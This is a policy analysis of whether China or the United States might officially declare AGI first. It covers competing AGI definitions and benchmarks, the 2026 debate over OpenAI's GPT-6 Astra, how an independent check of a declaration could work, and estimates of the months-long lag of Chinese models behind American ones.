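# Would China or the United States Announce AGI First, and What Would a Declaration Change?

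## Reaching AGI, declaring it and being believed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing it, a few Chinese executives also talk about it, and both governments treat advanced AI as vital to national security. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, a government could announce that its country has reached it before any such system exists or long after one does, or it might never make an announcement. Could rivalry between China and the United States lead either government to announce first? How would the announcement affect policy, especially if others did not believe it?

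Answering this question requires separating three events that discussions of AGI often conflate. Achievement occurs when a system meets a stated definition of AGI, whether or not anyone says so. Declaration is a government's formal public statement that its country has achieved AGI. Recognition occurs when rivals, allies, experts and the public accept that statement.

A developer or government could reach AGI without announcing it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, will score new AI models against a secret benchmark. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the agency will then inform developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark is meant to identify frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and does not test for AGI.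 Still, an agency in that position could learn that a system had passed an important threshold and not disclose it.

A government could declare AGI without having achieved it if an official were willing to use a loose definition, such as a system "better than most humans at most tasks". An OpenAI employee used that definition in 2024 to claim that the company had already reached AGI, which set off a dispute because other standards are stricter.

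There is no real case of a true AGI declaration that nobody believed, but a hypothetical one shows how it could happen. Suppose a Chinese ministry correctly announces that a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, is AGI, but refuses to let foreign experts examine it for fear of giving the technology away. American officials reply that DeepSeek copied American models and tuned the result to do well on tests. China would then have reached AGI and formally declared it without being believed. Recognition could fail even with goodwill on both sides. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, allows for the possibility that AGI's emergence will be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case there would be no single moment to verify.

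### AGI and superintelligence

In the CNAS study, AGI means human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which puts questions about future events to forecasters, uses "virtually all cognitive tasks". A system could meet the first definition but not the second, leaving much room for disagreement about whether it is AGI, and other definitions differ even more.

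Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond AGI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. But Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who uses the word may therefore be referring to existing AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

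### Who builds frontier AI

In the United States, private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the frontier models, mostly with private money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Experts at a University of Pennsylvania conference in October 2025 said that private labs, chipmakers, utilities and cloud companies, rather than the government, are placing the very large bets on AI infrastructure, according to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*.

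The US government has only a partial view of what these companies are doing. The June 2026 order created a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, Tech Policy Press noted, and the final text rules out any compulsory licence or advance clearance. The government can still restrict access to models, however. In the same month it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide, as The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restriction on Fable once new safeguards were in place.

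Companies build China's frontier models too, and the best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese party-state, however, has many more ways to steer them. USCC (2021), the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, reported that any firm employing three or more Communist Party members must set up a party committee, even if the state owns no shares in it. The state is now investing in AI companies too. Fortune (2026) found state-backed capital anchoring some of the largest Chinese funding rounds, and Cheng (2026), writing in the state-run China Daily, reported that Moonshot had taken investment from government funds in Beijing and Shanghai and from the state-owned operator China Mobile.

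Beijing has also acted against companies that displease it. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, recalled that regulators cancelled the $37 billion stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

Analysts disagree about how far all this amounts to central direction. Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks Washington overestimates it. Lin describes some 5,100 Chinese AI firms fighting price wars and poaching each other's staff, while more than thirty provincial governments back rival companies, often against Beijing's wishes. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided state funding. By June 2026 it was in advanced talks over a $7.35 billion investment led by the state-backed National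 AI Fund, a change Lin attributes more to a shortage of computing power than to political loyalty. Founders have still kept firm control. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, calculated from corporate filings that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6% of its Hangzhou company and that the June funding round left him with voting control. These companies probably compete like private firms until the party decides to overrule them.

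### Announcing someone else's system

In both countries, a government that declared AGI would usually be announcing a system that someone else had built, which would be unusual. When Washington announced the atomic bomb in 1945, it was describing its own project, which its own scientists had tested. A president who announced that an OpenAI model was AGI would be relying on evidence that OpenAI held about a product it sold. The company could immediately contradict the president. It could also have made the claim months earlier, leaving the government to endorse it, dispute it or say nothing.

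A Chinese company would be much less likely to contradict Beijing, given what happened to Ant. But many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and foreign experts could test such a model themselves within days. Beijing could prevent that only by holding the model back. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones, according to three people cited in a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A ban on release would protect the technology but make any claim about it somewhat less credible.

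A declaration is still possible, since governments already take some credit for private AI. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributed American leadership to the AI industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation, and praised his administration for cutting the previous one's rules. Presenting a company's AGI as a national success would go only slightly further.

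### Who could speak for each state

RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has ...* (2025) defines what would count as a declaration. The statement must come from someone speaking for the government in an official capacity, such as a head of state or government, a cabinet minister or an official spokesperson, or from a ministry or agency. It must use the term "AGI" or its full form and be presented as a formal announcement or a major claim. An offhand remark such as "this is practically AGI" does not count. A qualifying declaration counts whether or not the system really is AGI. When the question opened in December 2025, neither the United States nor China had made such a claim.

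The list of possible speakers for the United States is fairly clear: the president, a spokesperson on the president's behalf, a cabinet member such as the commerce secretary, or an agency. Agencies already make broad claims about the country's standing. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That claim to be ahead would hold whether or not anyone had reached AGI.

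It is harder to tell who speaks for China, because authority there runs through the Communist Party as well as the government. Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state, could make a declaration, and so could the premier or a ministry such as commerce or science and technology. State media rank below them and often carry official thinking, but their statements don't formally bind anyone. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), when Beijing proposed new controls on AI exports in October 2026, one explanation of the rules came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A week before the proposal, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

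RAND's list of speakers does not mention newspapers, broadcasters or party bodies. If the party's newspaper announced AGI on its front page and no ministry repeated the news, forecasters could argue for weeks over whether China had declared anything. Beijing might find that convenient, since it could watch the reaction before committing itself. A provincial government's boast would be even weaker evidence of a national declaration. Such boasts seem quite likely, since Lin describes provinces racing to claim credit for the next DeepSeek.

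A company's claim to have built AGI is easy to confuse with a declaration. The company has a product to sell, and its claim commits no government to anything, but the claim would become a declaration if an official formally repeated it. RAND would count "OpenAI has achieved AGI" as a declaration if a US official said it, and "DeepSeek has created AGI" if a Chinese official did.

A government may also say that its rival has reached AGI, or is about to. RAND excludes such statements, which is sensible for measuring declarations, but they could still affect policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American AI companies invoke the prospect of Chinese AGI when they lobby for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state-level regulation.

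### The race and the chips

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the idea of a race to AGI to an expectation that the first state to get there will gain an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". CNAS doubts that this advantage would come automatically, because a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The leader has a reason to keep quiet while it builds up a head start if the advantage comes from using the system, but it has a reason to announce early, perhaps too early, if much of the advantage comes from impressing allies, investors and opponents.

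Governments can influence the contest most directly through chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Exporters already needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, but those companies could still rent the same chips remotely from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the US government moved to close that route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to such companies. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where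 the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

The controls seem to have worked, up to a point. They have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), though Chinese companies are finding ways round them. Lin calls computing power China's "genuine weakness" but expects the controls to become less effective over time, and describes networks that smuggle chips through Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Beijing has also caused some of the shortage itself. When Washington relaxed its limits on one Nvidia chip, the H200, China restricted imports to protect its domestic chipmakers, as Brookings noted. China is also developing its own export controls. The October 2026 proposal covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters.

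Some analysts deny that the two countries are running the same race. Brookings sees American companies pursuing AGI while most Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because they lack the chips to pursue AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke went further in 2025, arguing that the race to AGI was really between American companies. That may have become less true since. By August 2026 CNAS judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was not yet as high a priority there as in Silicon Valley and might never be.

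## How AGI is defined and tested

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about technology and international security. He meant systems that could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", according to METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Almost nobody noticed the paper. The term caught on after a group of researchers independently chose it in 2002, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, had suggested it to them.

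Companies, researchers and forecasters have since written many definitions, which differ in what they measure and in who could check the result.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or who outside the company would judge. Another government could check a claim to have met this definition only indirectly, by watching whether employers replaced people, which might take years to become visible. METR lists definitions based on money, such as $100 billion in profits (a figure from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft) or 10% growth in world GDP. Auditors and statisticians could check those more easily, but a company might earn $100 billion from a system that few people would call generally intelligent.

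A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels of performance on non-physical tasks. "Emerging" AGI matches an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most such tasks, "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that "Competent" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that DeepMind placed no public system at that level. DeepMind did not set a fixed test for the levels, so two honest laboratories, one in each country, could rate the same model differently.

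*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The test covers ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10%, and only a total of 100% qualifies as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. Anyone can administer the tasks manually, so a rival state could repeat the test on any model it could use.

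Critics object to averaging the ten scores. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would instead give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero in one ability. These objections don't affect the 100% threshold, which requires a perfect score in every ability, but they would matter a good deal if a government declared AGI at 90%.

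DeepMind's founders disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His "full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. A claim of minimal AGI is easier to refute than to prove, because anyone with access to the model could do so by finding an ordinary mental task it can't do.

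Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he returned to the idea in 2026. Physicists in any country could judge the answer, but they would also have to inspect the training data, since even one later textbook could contain the theory.

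Hassabis also thinks AGI should come up with groundbreaking new conjectures, not just solve known ones, according to Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*. AI's mathematical work in late 2026 probably falls short of that. AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, along with a candidate framework for quantum gravity, but human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

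ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI with puzzles, emphasizes learning over knowledge. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize then compares the number of actions the model takes with the median for people who finished the same level. The foundation scores the test itself and keeps the scored games private. A rival state could try the public games but would have to trust the foundation about the rest.

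The forecasting site Metaculus needed rules strict enough to settle bets on the arrival date, and its AGI question, which dates from 2020, sets four requirements for a single system:

- It must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, with text, images and audio.
- It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.
- It must average 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each.
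- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Metaculus decides whether a system has met the criteria for AGI. Foreign experts could repeat the two written tests on a released model fairly cheaply, but the conversation and robot tests would need a supervised demonstration.

### GPT-6 Astra under these definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which set off a public argument about whether AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored lower on two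 tests of practical work, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Newer models have made little difference. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 99.95% for GPT-6, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | Yes | Aguilera Briones found that systems of 2024 and 2025 already did, judging by performance alone |
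| DeepMind's "Emerging" level | Yes | METR reports that earlier chatbots already had this rating |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Undecided | Very strong in mathematics, but no published rating covers most non-physical tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided, leaning no | Weak results on practical work, and no evidence that it beats people at most paid jobs |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Undecided, leaning no | It does not build up what it learns from one task to the next, as most people do |
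| ARC Prize's definition | Undecided | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI |
| Ten-ability score of 100% | Almost certainly no | No published score, but full marks would require long-term memory |
| Hassabis's full human range | No | It does not retain what it learns from one task to the next, which is part of the human range |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Cannot be decided | Its training covered a century of later physics |
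| Metaculus's four requirements | Not on public evidence | The published results include no robot assembly |

In December 2026, an American official could truthfully announce AGI by the standard in the top row. A Chinese official with a model well behind Astra could do the same, because systems from 2024 and 2025 already met that standard. Aguilera Briones tested this sort of claim against five families of definitions, and only the family based on task performance supported it. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is best read as a demonstration, but it is consistent with the more recent evidence on Astra.

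### Why a high score may not prove AGI

Models can do well on a test because their developers trained them on it, deliberately or not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites evidence of such contamination across widely used tests and adds that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize tries to prevent leaks by reporting top scores only on tasks it withholds.

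Even a well-guarded test can stop being useful within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Four months later, Astra had a nearly perfect score. A government that had chosen this test as its threshold in spring would have had to declare AGI in September. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

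The software around the model also affects its score. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write down, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, as OpenAI's own tools do, and Astra scored 99.9%. Both results are genuine, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how news coverage, including its own, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model had scored in the standard harness. Two governments could deliberately do the same, each quoting whichever figure helped it.

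An average can also hide how uneven a model is. Huxiu reported that Astra can work alone on tasks that take about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes if the user needs 80%. An AI running a small San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent, approved leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. These failures make it hard to argue that the same systems match people in every area, even though their results in mathematics still stand.

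Early visions of general AI also included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability score leave out physical skill. That is reasonable for a theory of the mind, but a defence ministry might care more about Gubrud's "industrial or military operations", many of which involve physical work.

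A company may also have a capability in its laboratory long before anyone else can use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in ordinary products; and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. AI could spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A declaration of AGI might refer to any of these stages, and a rival that assumed the last when the speaker meant the first would badly overestimate the threat.

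Outsiders cannot test a model that a company hasn't released. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society objects to counting the internal model's work as evidence about Astra. A government declaring AGI could easily make the same mistake by crediting one system with the best results of several.

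### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that how general a system is is separate from how clever it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks.

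Others have reached similar conclusions. A 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), describes the evidence for human-level AI as "clear" in its title. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* adds that critics keep raising the bar for AGI until it describes superintelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men's companies sell AI or the chips for it, and neither man defined AGI.

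Sceptics point to what the models still can't do. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things Astra can't (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Hassabis says today's models have a "goldfish brain" because they forget what they looked up once a session ends.

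Forrester's complaint seems fair against Bach, who wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people do. It is weaker against Hassabis's point about memory, because nearly every adult can remember what they learned at a new job from one week to the next, and a system that can't lacks an ordinary human ability. The disagreement is largely about whether AGI must keep learning after training. If breadth is enough, Agüera y Arcas is probably right that AGI has existed for several years.

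Aguilera Briones expects the dispute over whether AGI has arrived to continue whatever the models achieve, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different views of what counts as intelligence. If so, even a much better Chinese or American system would not automatically be recognized as AGI. Huxiu takes the dispute as proof that AGI has not arrived, but this seems doubtful because it assumes people would stop arguing once a system had achieved it.

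### How definitions change dates and policy

A review by Sarma and colleagues sets out eight definitions of AGI, from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that automate AI research or transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers checked and revised it. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Forecasting sites tend to give earlier dates, partly because they need concrete criteria, which are usually narrower and easier to meet. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people in the same organisation who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree widely.

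In crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An official who understood AGI as a system that improves itself might want emergency security measures around laboratories, while one who understood it as a system that can do office work might start with unemployment insurance. Neither official could tell from a one-line declaration by the other country which problem to prepare for.

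One response is to stop using AGI as a threshold. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI system could be dangerous in hacking, biological research or persuasion without being general. A government that waited for AGI could therefore act too late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie extra safeguards to specific dangerous abilities. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and there is no strong reason to think the risks begin exactly there.

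The alternatives to AGI as a policy threshold also have problems. A government could set a limit on the computation used to train a model, which is easier to observe than intelligence, but the same amount can produce models of very different ability, developers can stay just under the limit, and the figures are often secret. Tests for specific dangers are more informative, though each danger and each model needs its own tests. Most of the policy case for using AGI as a threshold assumes that it will be a single event, which CNAS already doubts. The term still has political force. According to Huxiu, Brockman called it more of a "spiritual" concept now that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer depends on it. A president or a ministry could use it in that way too.

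### What an independent check would need

Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that rival governments will probably assess it differently. Inspectors checking a declaration would need to use the model itself. They would have to confirm that it was the system the government had announced, choose the harness, and make sure that no people or other models were secretly helping. They would also need enough computing time to repeat the tests, because a model that succeeds half the time can look excellent in a single demonstration.

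Outside verification is easy with an open-weight model. It is much harder if the government wants to keep the system secret, like the Chinese ministry in the earlier example that refuses inspection. A government could partly solve this by publishing results that outsiders can verify without the model. Mathematicians anywhere can check a formal proof by computer, and a state that produced several major ones would be hard to dismiss. Such proofs would show great mathematical ability, but not how much people had helped or whether the same system could manage an office.

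A test for AGI would have to use new tasks. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions that change every month, tasks that a program generates during the test, and hidden question sets with strict limits on access. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a version of the Turing test in which the judge sets tasks that developers don't know in advance and so can't tune a model to. If China or the United States claimed AGI, each side could contribute sealed tasks and give them to skilled people as well as to the model. Some tasks should last for days, since current systems look weakest in memory and reliability.

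Finding judges both governments trust may be the hardest part. The testing bodies that Sarma and colleagues name, including METR, the research group Epoch AI and the British and American government institutes, are all in Western countries. The best-known definitions come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, and Huxiu observes that Chinese developers had no part in writing them. Beijing could reasonably object to an American company's definition applied by American examiners, just as Washington would object to a verdict from a Chinese ministry.

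Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the threshold. A joint panel of examiners from China, the United States and elsewhere could give acceptable answers to most of these questions. The two governments would have to fix the threshold before seeing any results, because otherwise whichever side was behind would have a strong incentive to raise it.

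## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Researchers measure the gap by comparing how well each country's best released models do on the same tests, and how long the trailing country takes to match the leader. They can't measure how far either country is from AGI, because there is no accepted test for it. American models have led since 2023. Published estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 range from about two to eight months, largely because analysts compare different models on different tests.

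### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The research group Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 7-point gap represents about six months of progress.

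In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the best American model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, which scored 162.5. The best Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, which scored 157.3. The gap of 5.2 points corresponds to 4.4 months.

A more direct method is to find the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score and count the months between the two releases. GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's level on 5 March 2026, 133 days before K3 came out, which is also 4.4 months. The same calculation for other Chinese models gives:

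| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |
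| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 |

The strongest Chinese models of 2026 were therefore four to five months behind when they came out. That is less than the average lag since 2023, which Epoch AI put at seven months in an earlier analysis, with a range of four to 14.

These figures are imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put K3 anywhere from seven months behind to less than three. The number of months that a point represents also depends on how fast scores are rising. Before reasoning models, the top score rose by only 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap would have meant 14 months.

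The two methods can also disagree. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 1.17 points per month, that would be a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch's own figure is four. The figures probably differ because the top score rises in jumps. A new American model can widen the gap in points overnight, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

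Two ways of estimating the lag also gave different results in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a later page from the same index, lists a best score of 173 for any model, 16 points above K3's 157. Dividing that gap by the rate of progress gives a lag of more than 13 months, but American models had passed K3's level only nine months before December. Neither figure fairly estimates China's lag, because Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and Claude Opus 4.5's score had risen from 150 to 152.

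### The Artificial Analysis index

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index whose results are more volatile. K3 entered it in third place in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, K3 was ninth, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave Moonshot's October model 55 points on an index of ten tests, placing it fourth. Schock (2026) reported in *Aufholjagd* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the original K3 scored 44. K3 had scored 57 in July on an earlier version of the index, so comparing the July and October figures directly would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's models had become worse.

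The near-tie had ended by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis had apparently changed its tests again, and American companies had since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, so K3.1 Pro fell behind without getting worse. A Chinese official claiming near-parity would have had good evidence in late October but much weaker evidence six weeks later.

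Scores on the index don't rise by a steady number of points per month, so its gaps can't be converted into a time lag as Epoch's can. EconoTimes cites a separate Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model.

### Government tests and the "3 percent" gap

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Live in the Future, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report implied a lag of only two months. CAISI used 16 benchmarks, including a software test it built internally and a set of puzzles whose questions are not fully public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

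CAISI has a political stake in the size of the gap. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But Epoch's independent data put DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.5 months behind, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of model is more of a problem. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, came out four days before V4 Pro and was only five months behind, so eight months seems right for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole.

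The size of the gap also depends on the task. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was weaker at hacking and software engineering than GPT-5 and even the older Claude Opus 4. On Epoch's general index, however, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about three points higher than Opus 4. A defence ministry would probably care more about CAISI's results.

Chinese state media tend to report the gap as a percentage. In October, China Daily reported a gap of "around 3 percent", a figure from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. Bloomberg had put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May, and the latest fall followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

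A percentage gap between two models' test scores does not measure how far behind one is in time. On Epoch's scale, K3 scored 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 and was 4.4 months behind it, but the percentage would have been different if Epoch had chosen another starting point for the scale. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scored about 5% below Opus 5.5 in October and about 20% below the leaders in December.

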